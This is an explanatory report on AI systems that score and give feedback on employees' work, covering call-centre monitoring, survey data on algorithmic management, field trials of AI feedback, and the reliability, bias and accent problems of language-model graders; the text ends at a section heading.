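# Automated AI feedback on people's work: what it gains and what it risks

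## How AI systems evaluate people at work

Automated AI feedback is an assessment of a person's or team's work that an AI system produces from recorded work data, sometimes with advice. It is a form of algorithmic management, the use of software to partly or fully automate managers' tasks, such as instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. Employers have used machines to count and time work for decades. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now also review the content of the work and comment on it in sentences.

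Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises on probate, wills and estates, uses such a system, from OpenAI, on phone calls between staff and clients. It checks more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers a percentage score and pass or fail marks. In October 2026 *The Guardian* published the account of a whistleblower, who called the system "oppressive and dystopian". The system was then only a couple of months old and covered dozens of staff, according to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026), and the firm also used the data in part to look for ways to raise sales. In *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026), the firm replied that it can now review every customer conversation and that it uses the results for support, coaching and development. It had received no formal complaints or grievances. After two months, this is weak evidence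 that staff accept the system, since people who dislike it may grumble for some time before they file anything.

### From a phone call to a score

A system of this kind works in steps, and each step takes over whatever the last one produced, mistakes included.

The employer first has to record the work. In a call centre, the phone system stores the audio and logs who answered, when, and for how long. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* lists other things that employers record, such as workers' physical location, their keystrokes per minute and the tone and pitch of their conversations with customers. It also describes how Amazon tracks many of its warehouse workers through handheld scanners, badge swipes and workstation software. Using technology to observe, record and analyse how people do their jobs is called electronic performance monitoring. Work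 that leaves no record, such as ten minutes spent helping a new colleague, is left out of the evaluation.

Software then turns the recording into text or numbers. For a call, speech recognition produces a transcript and usually marks who said what. A plain transcript leaves out pauses and tone of voice, so the model misses them unless the software adds them as labels or the model processes the audio directly. Small errors at this stage can make the later evaluation wrong. If the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", a check on whether the adviser quoted the right fee will fail an adviser who did.

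The system then scores the work against a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of what it takes to meet each one, like the mark scheme for a school essay. The language model is used mainly for this step.

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. To make it grade a call, a developer writes an instruction, called a prompt, that includes the transcript, a criterion and the required form of the answer. Suppose the criterion is "The adviser explained the fee before the client agreed to go ahead." The developer might request "pass", "fail" or "not applicable", followed by a one-sentence reason and the line of the transcript that supports it. The model uses all of this text to assign a probability to each possible next word. If the adviser named the fee early in the call, the model gives "pass" a much higher probability than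 "fail", and the surrounding software stores "pass" as the verdict. The software either repeats this for each criterion or lists all the criteria in one prompt, which costs less but requires the model to process more at once. Many current models also write out some reasoning before giving a verdict.

The model judges what counts as "explained" from patterns in its training text, plus any definitions and graded examples the developer has put in the prompt, so nobody has to write down an exact rule. Changing "explained the fee" to "mentioned the fee" can therefore change the verdict on the same call. When the probabilities of a pass and a fail are close, the same call can pass on one run and fail on the next.

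Rose writes that Co-op's system has been "trained" to assess its 50-odd aspects. In ordinary usage, that could mean either that developers adjusted the model on examples of graded calls or that somebody just wrote the criteria into a prompt. Writing a prompt is much cheaper, and it lets a firm change its criteria for a good call in an afternoon.

Simple arithmetic turns the verdicts into a percentage. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the call passes criterion $i$ and 0 if it fails, and let $w_i$ be the weight that the employer gives to that criterion. A typical score is then

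$$S = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

with any criterion that does not apply to the call left out of both sums. With fifty criteria of equal weight, each is worth two points, and a call that misses four of them scores 92. The employer can add a pass mark, or rule that one failure (not checking the caller's identity, say) sinks the whole call. These are management choices, and the model has no part in them. Two advisers can both score 92 although one forgot some courtesies and the other gave wrong information about a will, unless somebody has thought to weight the criteria differently.

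The model can then draft feedback from the verdicts and the transcript, in a few sentences that cover what went well, what the adviser left out, and what to try next time. It can do this in the same pass as the scoring. The worker often sees only this text, which will read fluently whether or not the verdicts it is based on are right.

In the last step, a manager or a program acts on the evaluation, for example by booking a coaching session or moving a worker down a leaderboard. QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026) summarises an investigation by the news outlet Capital & Main, which found that fast-food chains such as Domino's, Papa Johns and Burger King were using or testing tools that track delivery drivers' speed, employees' friendliness and upselling, and how long routine tasks take. Some of these systems produce individual scores and rankings that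 can influence scheduling, discipline and job security.

### Counting and judging

A keystroke counter adds up events without a rubric or a language model, and the same events always give the same total. A worker who disputes the total can ask for a recount, but disputes are usually about whether keystrokes matter. When a language model evaluates the work, people can also dispute whether its verdict is correct, and repeating the evaluation will not settle that. For example, two experienced supervisors might listen to the same recording and disagree about whether an adviser showed empathy to a widow asking about her husband's estate.

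A language model can try to judge whether a client came away from a call knowing what to do next, and it can do this for every call. A counter can record that the call lasted nine minutes, but it can't assess what the client understood.

Some systems use AI to recognize speech but evaluate it with a simple word count. Burger King is testing headsets with an AI assistant called Patty. Durbin (2026) reported in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* that the system can track when employees say key words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and share that with managers. This method counts a sarcastic "thank you" but misses a helpful reply such as "sorry about the wait, I'll fix that for you now". The company seems aware of the limits. According to NACS's *Burger King Tests AI Agent to Coach Workers*, its chief digital officer, Thibault Roux, described the keywords as one mechanism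 the company had used while working out how to define friendliness.

### Feedback, evaluation and decision

If an adviser's call scores 78 against a pass mark of 80, telling her that she never said how long probate would take is feedback, meaning information about the work that she can use. Marking the call as a fail is an evaluation, a judgement of how good the work was. Withholding her bonus is a decision. It helps to assess each separately, because the feedback may be useful even if the pass mark is unreasonable, and the evaluation may be accurate even if the decision is harsh.

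An employer can use an assessment either solely to help the person improve (developmental use) or to decide pay, promotion, discipline or dismissal (evaluative use).

An employer can use the same scores for coaching, bonuses and layoffs without collecting any new data. A team leader might discuss an employee's score of 78 in a coaching session. In December, a different manager might average the year's scores to divide up the bonus pool, and in a bad year someone might sort them to decide whom to lay off. An employer who says that a system is "for coaching" is therefore describing an intention, which may be sincere but may also change with the next director.

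Co-op says its system is for coaching and development, while the whistleblower says it gives pass and fail scores that managers use to analyse employees' performance. Both accounts could be accurate, because managers can use the same scores for both purposes. Burger King similarly told Durbin that its tool, Patty, is "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts", and that managers can use it to recognise their teams.

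Besides stating how they intend to use individual scores, employers can delete them once coaching ends or keep them from whoever sets pay. A written rule against certain uses is weaker than either measure because people can break it, but workers can cite it.

### How much a person still does

JPMorgan Chase, the American bank, lets managers use an internal chatbot to help write performance reviews. Carrier Management (2025) reports that in its guidelines the bank calls the technology "not a substitute for human judgment" and forbids managers to use AI to assign performance scores or to make pay or promotion decisions. The chatbot generates a draft from the user's own prompts, and Finextra's *JPMorgan lets staff use AI to help write performance reviews* notes that the bank calls the result a "starting point" and holds employees responsible for what they submit. Under these rules, the manager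 does most of the judging, such as deciding that someone had a good year, and the software writes the text. How far that holds in practice depends on the prompt, since a manager who types two lines and accepts five paragraphs has let the model supply a good part of the assessment.

Other managers have AI do more of the reading. Benjamin Levick, who leads AI and operations at the corporate card company Ramp, told the same reporters that he uses AI to summarise peer feedback and the work that employees submitted over the year, and then writes a review with his own thoughts as "the primary driver". He still forms his own opinion, but the summary affects which parts of the year he sees.

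At Co-op, by contrast, the system evaluates first and the manager receives the result. According to Tech Times UK, the firm insists that the technology is a support tool and does not make decisions. A manager can presumably still listen to a recording and disagree with the score, but firms adopt such systems because managers lack the time to listen to everything, so most scores will stand unless somebody has a reason to check them. Talent Signal, from the payroll company Rippling, also evaluates before the manager does. It analyses a new employee's first 90 days of output, such as customer queries or code, takes the complexity of the tasks into account, and labels the person "high potential", "typical" or "pay attention". Managers can then respond to the label with a thumbs up or down.

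Burger King's Patty talks to workers through their headsets, which removes the manager from part of the exchange. Workers can ask it how to make a menu item, or tell it to take an item off the digital menu when an ingredient runs out. It is only a partial example of AI giving feedback directly, because the speech that Durbin describes is mostly instructions and stock updates, while the politeness data goes to managers. Accounts of that data conflict. Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* says that Patty scores workers on friendliness. eWeek's *Burger King's New AI Assistant Guides Staff, Tracks Politeness* describes aggregated figures on how often staff use the phrases, with summaries of service trends at a location, which fits the company's denial that it grades individuals. If the company knows who wore which headset on which shift, it could easily produce individual figures, so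 the dispute is probably more about what Burger King chooses to show its managers than about what the technology can do. Patty would need little technical change to tell a cashier that she had forgotten to greet the last customer, but the change would be much larger for the cashier.

In the most automated form of evaluation, the system itself applies the consequences. Ride-hailing apps come closest to this. *Your boss is watching* (2025) describes how Dora Manriquez, who drives for Uber and Lyft in the San Francisco Bay Area, has a driving score at each company that depends partly on how often she accepts rides. The scores can affect which benefits and discounts she gets, so she cannot afford to turn down too many badly paid trips. She cannot see how the systems work, or tell whether anyone at either company looks at her score before a benefit changes. Automating consequences this way doesn't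 require advanced AI. An acceptance rate is just accepted rides divided by offered ones, and an employer willing to automate the outcome needs only a rule that links it to a score.

The software does not fix any of these arrangements. Co-op could add its percentage to a bonus formula, and a manager who approves every label without checking it has in effect handed the decision to the software. Legal definitions of an automated decision, which a later section covers, have to deal with this kind of approval.

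### How common it is

*How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has the broadest figures. It summarises an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The survey asked about 15 uses of software, grouped into instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. The table gives the percentage of managers whose firms provide each type of tool.

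| Type of tool | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of any type | 90 | 79 | 40 |
| Instruction | about 90 | 69 | 25 |
| Monitoring | about 90 | 67 | 32 |
| Evaluation | about 90 | 35 | 11 |

American firms also use more of the tools. Over three-quarters of US managers said their firm had ten or more of the 15. Within Europe, the use of evaluation tools ranges from 27% in Italy to 40% in France. In every country, firms are more likely to use software to help reward good work (23% on average) than to help punish poor work (14%).

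These figures cover more than AI. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), the full paper behind the summary, defines algorithmic management as the use of software that "may include" AI. The definition extends to tools that collect data about workers without processing it, so a program that logs when people clock in would count. The OECD itself attributes its high totals to this breadth. The figure is lower when the question is narrower. *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that a quarter of European workplaces use algorithms or AI for decisions that affect employees' working lives.

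The 35% figure for evaluation tools in Europe seems more relevant to this report, but it may also miss some firms that use AI to give feedback. The OECD classes software that tracks the "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails" as monitoring, while its evaluation category covers setting targets, rewarding, sanctioning and keeping leaderboards. A firm that scored calls as Co-op does, and used the scores only for coaching, might therefore report using monitoring tools but not evaluation tools.

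The evidence on AI in particular is thinner, and most of it comes from companies with something to sell. In a Headway survey of 1,000 managers, 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review, according to TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* (October 2026). The article compares this with 41% in a "similar" survey a year earlier, but the difference is not evidence of a decline, because the two surveys probably covered different groups. The earlier figure probably comes from a ZeroBounce survey, which Tech Edition's *Managers increasingly turn to AI for performance reviews* describes as covering 1,000 US professionals, including employees as well as managers. *AI performance review playbook*, from the business software vendor HubSpot, gives 35% for managers and staff together. About a third is a fair working figure for the share of people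 who use AI to write reviews, though the uncertainty is wide.

Surveys on weightier decisions, such as promotions and layoffs, report more alarming results but deserve more suspicion. Resume Builder's *Half of managers use AI to determine who gets promoted and fired*, a 2025 survey of 1,342 US managers, found that more than one in five of those who manage with AI frequently let it make final decisions without human input. HR Dive reported that nearly all said they would step in if they disagreed with the AI, but stepping in only after noticing a problem is less oversight than checking each case. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) notes that the answers don't show what the managers were using AI to do; some may only have been organising data for reviews. *3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off*, a July 2026 survey commissioned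 by ResumeTemplates.com, covered only US managers who already used AI to help make decisions about their staff (1,000 of them), so it cannot show how common the practice is among managers in general.

Managers who use these tools have mixed views of them. In the OECD survey, 60% said that algorithmic management had improved the quality of their decisions, yet nearly two-thirds of users had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Managers also said that they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations (27%) and that workers' physical and mental health was inadequately protected (27%). American managers tended to think that the tools reduce bias, while managers in Europe and Japan more often saw no effect or an increase. Nearly 90% said that their firm had at least one safeguard, most often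 written guidelines, and almost two-thirds of firms had consulted workers or their representatives. The survey did not test whether these safeguards work, and the OECD says that their efficacy still needs research.

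## What is gained by automating feedback

Most managers in the OECD survey thought that algorithmic management had improved their decisions. This doesn't show whether workers do their jobs any better after feedback from a machine, which a few field trials have tried to measure.

People who sell or study these systems often credit them with "scalability", a term that covers four gains an employer can have separately. Coverage means the system examines all of a person's work instead of a sample. Speed means feedback arrives while the worker still remembers the task. Consistency means everyone's work faces the same criteria, whichever manager is on shift. Reach means feedback gets to people who would otherwise have none. A firm that scores every call but shows agents the results only at their annual review, for example, has coverage without speed.

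The consistency of automated feedback is easy to overrate. Software doesn't get tired or favor friends, but a language model can judge the same work differently from one run to the next, and a badly written criterion makes the feedback unfair to everyone. The main trials did not vary consistency or speed separately, so we don't know how much of the benefit comes from either. They provide more evidence about coverage, reach, and a gain that the word "scalability" doesn't include, which is more detailed feedback on the same piece of work.

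### What a sample misses

Suppose an agent in a call centre makes 100 calls a day and her manager listens to five of them, picked at random. On 10% of her calls she quotes the wrong fee. Each call that the manager hears has a 90% chance of being free of the mistake, so the chance of hearing it at least once that day is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

or 41%. On most days, then, she quotes the wrong fee about ten times and nobody corrects her. A system that checks every call would catch it the same day, provided that it can recognise a wrong fee.

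Over a month of 22 working days the manager hears 110 calls and is almost certain to come across the mistake. It is harder to tell how often she makes it. If the true rate is $p$ and the manager hears $n$ calls, the standard error, roughly the typical gap between the rate in the sample and the true rate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $n = 110$ this comes to about 2.9 percentage points, so the sample could easily show anything from 4% to 16%. If the system scores all 2,200 calls, the figure falls to 0.6 points. (It doesn't fall to zero because even a full month of calls is only a sample of the agent's habits.)

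The extra precision matters when a manager compares people. If a colleague gets the fee wrong on 15% of calls, a manager who hears 110 calls from each agent would put the two in the wrong order in roughly one month out of eight. With all the calls, that would almost never happen. Reviewing every call also helps with rare mistakes. An agent who forgets to check the caller's identity on 1% of her calls does so about 22 times a month, and in one month out of three, a manager who hears only 110 calls will hear none of them.

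Five calls a day are enough to catch an ordinary bad habit, though, since the manager will usually hear it within two or three days. Much of the statistical gain is therefore in ranking people, which is more useful for dividing up bonuses than for coaching. The arithmetic also holds only if the scores are right. If the system misjudges a certain type of call, scoring more calls repeats the error.

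The samples used in practice are often worse than random ones. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studies the call centre of a large European asset manager, where trainers used to pick three calls per agent from the month or so since the last training session. Trainers and agents both complained that these calls were unrepresentative, and sometimes argued about them. In 2023 the company began giving trainers AI-generated data on every call, such as how long the agent kept the client on hold, what the call was about, and whether the agent used filler words or hedges like "maybe". The software only attached labels the company had defined in advance. It wrote no feedback, and the trainers decided what to pass on in their regular one-to-one sessions.

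Two teams switched to the new system in May and two in July, while a fifth waited until after the study, so the researchers could compare agents whose trainers had the data with agents whose trainers did not. The study covered 147 agents and nearly 188,000 calls. In the researchers' preferred estimate, the new system shortened the average call by about 60 seconds, or 9%. Customer satisfaction rose by about 5%, which is some evidence that agents weren't simply rushing customers off the phone, but the increase was only marginally significant and customers rated just 7% of calls.

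This comes close to a field test of coverage, but besides getting extra calls, trainers could filter the data to find the topics on which an agent struggled, so part of the benefit may come from better-organised information. The company also did not choose the order of the teams at random. With only five teams, each with its own trainer, one unusually good trainer could account for some of the effect.

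### More detail from the same five calls

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on automated feedback. It took place at a large financial services company in Asia, given the pseudonym Omega Corp, whose call centre phones borrowers who are more than 15 days late with a payment. For one month, 265 recently hired employees each made 100 calls a day and received a daily email about the previous day's calls. The email quoted each mistake, such as vague information or an insult to the customer, and suggested better wording.

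The company randomised whether an AI system or a human manager produced the feedback, and separately randomised whether the email named the AI system or "a manager in the quality control department" as its source. About half the employees were therefore told the wrong source. This design made it possible to separate the quality of the advice from people's reaction to the label, which an ordinary trial comparing correctly labelled AI and manager feedback could not have done.

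| Real source | Stated source | Employees | Average collected per day (local currency) | Mistakes identified per email | Week-one mistakes gone by week four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 64 | 11,212 | 23.5 | 14.1 |
| AI | Manager | 69 | 11,882 | 24.5 | 18.4 |
| Manager | AI | 66 | 9,994 | 11.0 | 5.3 |
| Manager | Manager | 66 | 10,489 | 10.7 | 6.3 |

Employees whose feedback actually came from the AI collected 12.9% more than those whose feedback came from managers. This is the deployment effect, the change in performance caused by having AI rather than a manager produce the feedback, whatever workers are told about its source. Employees whose emails named the AI as the source collected 5.4% less than those whose emails named a manager. This is the disclosure effect, the change caused by telling workers the feedback is from AI, whatever its real source. Each effect was about the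 same size in both halves of the experiment.

An honest employer would choose between the top and bottom rows of the table. On those figures, switching from managers to AI and telling staff about it raised collections by 6.9%. A company could get the remaining gain only by misleading its staff.

Scale does not explain these gains, because the company limited the AI to five calls per employee per day, the same number that managers reviewed. Both kinds of feedback arrived daily in the same format, but the AI's was more detailed. It identified more than twice as many mistakes and suggested about 1.9 fixes for each, compared with 1.2 from managers. In a pilot, fewer than 1% of its identifications were wrong.

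The managers were experienced but busy. Each reviewed about 110 calls a day, which in an eight-hour day leaves less than four and a half minutes to hear a call and write it up. That was their normal workload, so the comparison reflects the company's actual practice, but a manager with more time might have found more. Six managers covered about 132 employees by sampling one call in twenty, because reviewing every call at the same pace would have taken 120 managers.

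More detailed feedback plausibly led employees to learn more and therefore collect more money. The last column of the table suggests this, though when a reviewer identifies twice as many mistakes at the start, there are also more that can disappear later. Tong and colleagues call their evidence for this chain of effects "suggestive" because they randomised the source of the feedback, not its level of detail.

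The researchers surveyed employees after the experiment to look for the causes of the disclosure effect. Employees whose emails named the AI trusted the quality of the feedback less and worried more that AI would replace them. They also corrected fewer mistakes. The loss from disclosure was clear among people with up to three months at the company and undetectable among those with four or more. This is weak evidence that experienced staff don't mind AI feedback, since no one in the study had been there for more than seven months.

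Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply elsewhere. Debt collection at Omega Corp was close to scripted, with an agreed goal and a library of good and bad phrases. The AI was older than today's language models and worked largely by measuring how much an employee's words differed from recommended ones. A low error rate at that task is weak evidence of how well a system would judge a lawyer's advice or a nurse's bedside manner. The employees were about 20 years old on average and still on probation, and the experiment lasted a month. It also had no group without feedback. Even employees who got ordinary feedback from managers collected 9.5% more than in the month before, and some of that increase probably came from beginners getting used to the job.

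### Feedback for people who had none

At Omega Corp, AI replaced feedback that employees were already getting. Trials with language models are more useful for the many kinds of work where people would realistically get no feedback otherwise.

Scientific conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers, and authors often complain that the reviews are vague. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested a system that comments on the reviews themselves (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). The test took place at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an AI conference that received 44,831 reviews. The researchers randomly selected about half of the reviews for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system could post private comments with suggestions for making criticism more specific or the tone more professional, or with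 a pointer to a part of the paper that might answer the reviewer's question. Reviewers knew that a language model had written the comments and were free to ignore them.

For each review, two language models drafted comments independently, a third merged them, a fourth removed anything inaccurate or petty, and a fifth formatted the result. Automated tests then checked, for example, that each comment did more than repeat the reviewer's words. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review, or around $10,000 for the conference. The organisers could not have found people to comment on some 20,000 reviews within an hour of submission at that price.

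Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of reviewers in the control group. Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions, a little under a fifth of those the system made. Being selected for feedback lengthened the average review by 14 words and authors' replies by 6%. Of the papers with at least one selected review, 32.3% were accepted, compared with 30.8% of papers with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

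Longer reviews are not necessarily better, so the researchers also asked two AI researchers to compare original and revised versions without knowing which was which. The two preferred the revision in 89 of 100 cases. But the test included only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result can't be generalized to the average reviewer. Thakkar and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that length sways people who judge reviews. The trial shows that cheap, optional comments get a fair number of busy experts to revise their work, probably for the better. The evidence that the comments improved the conference's decisions is much weaker.

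Teachers are in a similar position, because coaches who observe lessons are expensive and most teachers never have one. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) summarises three earlier randomised trials of automated feedback based on recordings or transcripts. Online mentors who received it talked 5% less and built on students' ideas 10% more often. Instructors on a large online course built on students' contributions 13% more. Teachers in ordinary school classrooms asked 20% more "focusing" questions, which draw out a student's own thinking, but the other measured features of classroom talk did not change.

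Their new trial covered 1,030 volunteer tutors, mostly high school students, who taught small online groups preparing for the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance test. A third received no feedback. The rest received figures on how much they had talked and excerpts from their sessions. Roughly every other session, they also received suggestions that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, had written from the transcript. The feedback usually appeared within a few hours, in time for the next session.

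Tutors who received feedback invited learners' ideas 8% more often and built on what learners said 9% more often. Their learners explained their reasoning 15% more often. The gain in reasoning is the most convincing because the feedback never displayed that measure, so tutors had no number to aim at. But it was small, about one extra instance of reasoning for every four hours of teaching. Tutors still did more than 90% of the talking, and Demszky and colleagues found no change in practice test scores, attendance or satisfaction over the four weeks.

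Interviews with 17 tutors help explain both the success and its limits. Three of them independently said they had replaced "Does anyone have any questions?" with "What questions do you have?" The developers had put exactly that advice in the model's prompt, so one sentence from a developer changed how strangers taught. Ten of the 17 said the hardest part of tutoring was getting learners to engage, which advice to the tutor could not guarantee. A worker can follow good feedback and still see little improvement if the result depends on someone else.

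How many people automated feedback reaches also depends on how many read it. Five of the tutors spent less time on the feedback over the weeks, and nearly three-quarters of the ICLR reviewers who got comments did not change their reviews. In a trial with students, *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) found that being able to request feedback did not by itself significantly raise scores on a later test.

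### Weak, average and strong performers

Averages like these can hide large differences between people. Luo, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents*, ran randomised field experiments at two financial technology companies to see who benefits most when an AI coach replaces a human one. The software analysed agents' conversations with customers and gave the agents advice on how to improve. In the experiment with 429 agents, those in the middle of the performance ranking gained most from the AI coach, while the weakest and strongest gained little.

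The reasons differed at the two ends of the ranking. The weakest agents suffered most from information overload, while the strongest were the most averse to taking advice from AI (Weingarden, 2020, *Press Release From the Journal of Marketing*). The researchers then gave a separate group of 100 low-ranked agents an AI coach that offered less feedback at a time, and the agents' performance improved substantially. In a further experiment with 451 agents from the top and bottom of the ranking, both groups did best when a human manager passed on the AI's feedback.

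The risk of overload is a reason for caution about the Omega Corp result. An email that lists 24 mistakes is more thorough than one that lists 11, but the beginners who most need help may not be able to use it. New employees at Omega Corp did improve with feedback this detailed, possibly because each mistake came with replacement wording, which is easier to act on than general advice, and because new employees are not necessarily weak ones.

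The European call centre fits this pattern too. Fouarge and colleagues found that calls became 17% shorter for agents with less than four months of service and 7% shorter for the rest. Newer agents mainly cut the time that clients spent on hold, which suggests that training had filled gaps in their knowledge. Longer-serving agents used fewer filler words and hedges. The software produced data on every call, but the agents never saw it directly, and a trainer chose what to discuss. An employer can therefore analyse every call without giving more feedback, using the results to find the two things that an agent should work on next and leaving out the rest.

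### Skill, turnover and pay

Most of these trials measured performance while people were still receiving feedback, so they cannot show whether people had learned something lasting or were relying on a daily reminder. Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a trial with students in which almost all the benefits disappeared once the researchers removed the language model's feedback. In *More than a Judge* (2026), freelance software testers who had received AI feedback on their bug reports also did better on later tasks with different applications, but there were only 20 of them.

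*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) suggests that feedback matters in training as well as practice. In the experiment, 94 novice counsellors practised on patients simulated by a language model, some with AI feedback and some without. Empathy declined after practice alone, and the feedback prevented this decline. The session lasted only 75 minutes, so we don't know whether the benefit would last through a year of work with real clients.

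The studies also don't establish whether AI feedback makes people quit, and turnover is expensive for call centres. Nobody left during the single month of Omega Corp's experiment, which helped the statistics but left the researchers unable to answer that question. A firm that gains 7% in collections but loses more of its trained staff each year could easily end up worse off. The trial of tutors lasted four weeks per course and the call-centre study followed agents for a few months, so both were also too short to settle it.

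The largest gap in the evidence is how feedback works when employers also use it to decide pay or promotion. The Omega Corp managers who gave feedback had no say over promotion or dismissal, which the human resources department decided. At ICLR, only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see the comments, which played no part in decisions on papers. The tutors were unpaid volunteers. In all three trials, the feedback was meant to help people improve, and in that setting a worker can admit a mistake and try something new with little risk. If the same feedback also set a bonus, people would have reason to dispute it, hide their errors or work only to satisfy the rubric, and the 12.9% from Omega Corp is no guide to what would happen then.

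## What an automated score measures and what it misses

An employer who wants to tie a bonus to an automated score needs to know what the score measures. Test designers look at reliability, which is how consistent a score is across repeated measurements. They also look at construct validity, which is how well the score measures the quality the employer is interested in, such as an adviser's skill at explaining probate.

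Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, summarise the classical theory of reliability in two short formulas:

$$X = T + E, \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

Here $X$ is the score a person gets, $T$ is their "true score", $E$ is random error, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance, which measures how much each quantity varies between people. The name "true score" is misleading, because it means only the average the person would get over many repeats. If a scorer takes five points off everyone with a certain accent, that deduction is part of $T$ and does not lower the score's reliability.

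### Consistent and wrong

In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight language models (models that anyone can download and run) grade 1,000 essays by American school students. Human raters had already scored the essays from 1 to 6. The researchers also graded the essays by length alone, using 100 of the human scores to convert word counts into grades. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, grading by length reached 0.688 with the human raters, higher than the best model's 0.604.

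Scoring essays by word count is perfectly reliable, since the same essay always gets the same score. It also predicts human grades fairly well, because students with more to say tend to write more. But it doesn't measure the quality of an argument, and a student who knew the method could raise their score by padding. An automated score's agreement with human raters is therefore weaker evidence of validity than vendors tend to suggest.

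Language models that grade calls can fail in the same way. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, gave 18 models 3,000 real transcripts and a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had acknowledged the customer's concern. They changed something that should make no difference, such as the agent's name, and counted how often the verdict reversed. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, reversed 10.57% of its verdicts after an irrelevant change. An employer who checked only for consistency would have missed this, because the model gave the same verdicts every time it graded an unchanged transcript.

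The table shows how often verdicts reversed, averaged over the models.

| What the researchers varied | Verdicts that reversed (%) |
|---|---|
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4 |
| Agent's name plus cultural cues in speech, suggesting another ethnicity | 9.7 |
| Customer's profile, such as "VIP" | 9.6 |
| Agent's past scores | 9.0 |
| Agent's gender (name and pronouns) | 6.8 |
| Agent's name alone, suggesting another ethnicity | 6.0 |

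These figures count reversals in both directions, so they don't show that the models mark down any particular group. Some of the reversals are also random, though for Claude Sonnet 4, the most stable model overall, irrelevant changes reversed 5.4% of verdicts, while repeating the evaluation unchanged reversed only 1.3%. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which sells call-centre software. Newer models may well do better, but the results still give a reason to test a system with altered transcripts before trusting it, which takes little effort.

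### Missing context and poor proxies

A score can also be wrong because the recording leaves out the reason for what happened. A nine-minute call looks slow if the model doesn't know that the firm's case system had crashed, or that the client's husband had died the week before. More background can help, but the table suggests choosing it carefully, since old coaching notes had the largest effect of anything the researchers tried. An agent with a reputation for coldness could fail on empathy in April partly because of what a manager wrote in March. Background about the call itself, such as a note that the system was down, is more useful than notes about last month's calls, which mostly make the model more likely to repeat an old judgement.

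Employers often score a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what they care about. Sentiment analysis, which classifies the tone of a customer's words as positive, neutral or negative, is a common proxy for good service. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, tested it on 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform. Customers had rated 3,911 of them, and the correlation between sentiment and ratings was only 0.36. When the software labelled a customer's tone negative, the customer had given a low rating just 29% of the time. The software also missed 70% of the low ratings. One customer politely thanked the agent for help with a refund that would not go through, then gave the lowest possible rating.

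Asking a language model, GPT-5.4, to estimate the customer's satisfaction worked better. The correlation rose to 0.47, and about half of the conversations the model flagged had low ratings, but it missed 69% of the low-rated conversations. Potteiger works for Dimension Labs, which sells this kind of analysis, so this modest improvement is more believable than a large one would be. Even a perfect prediction of the rating would be a doubtful measure of the agent, because customers also give low ratings when they dislike the refund policy.

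### Accents

Most call scoring starts from a transcript. The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or added words for every 100 spoken. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), the best current systems have error rates of about 2% on speech read aloud and 5–12% on spontaneous speech.

Those averages hide large differences between speakers. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English. The gap shrank reliably with newer systems in only two of the eight sets.

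The gap will be smaller for a typical non-native speaker using a good current system, because the researchers chose the worst accent each time and averaged over some weak early systems. But even with a ten-point gap, if an agent speaks 600 words in a call, the transcript will contain 60 more errors than a colleague's. Most will be harmless, but a few will change a verdict, for instance by deleting the word "not". The reversal rates above don't include these errors because that experiment began with finished transcripts.

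### What language models reward

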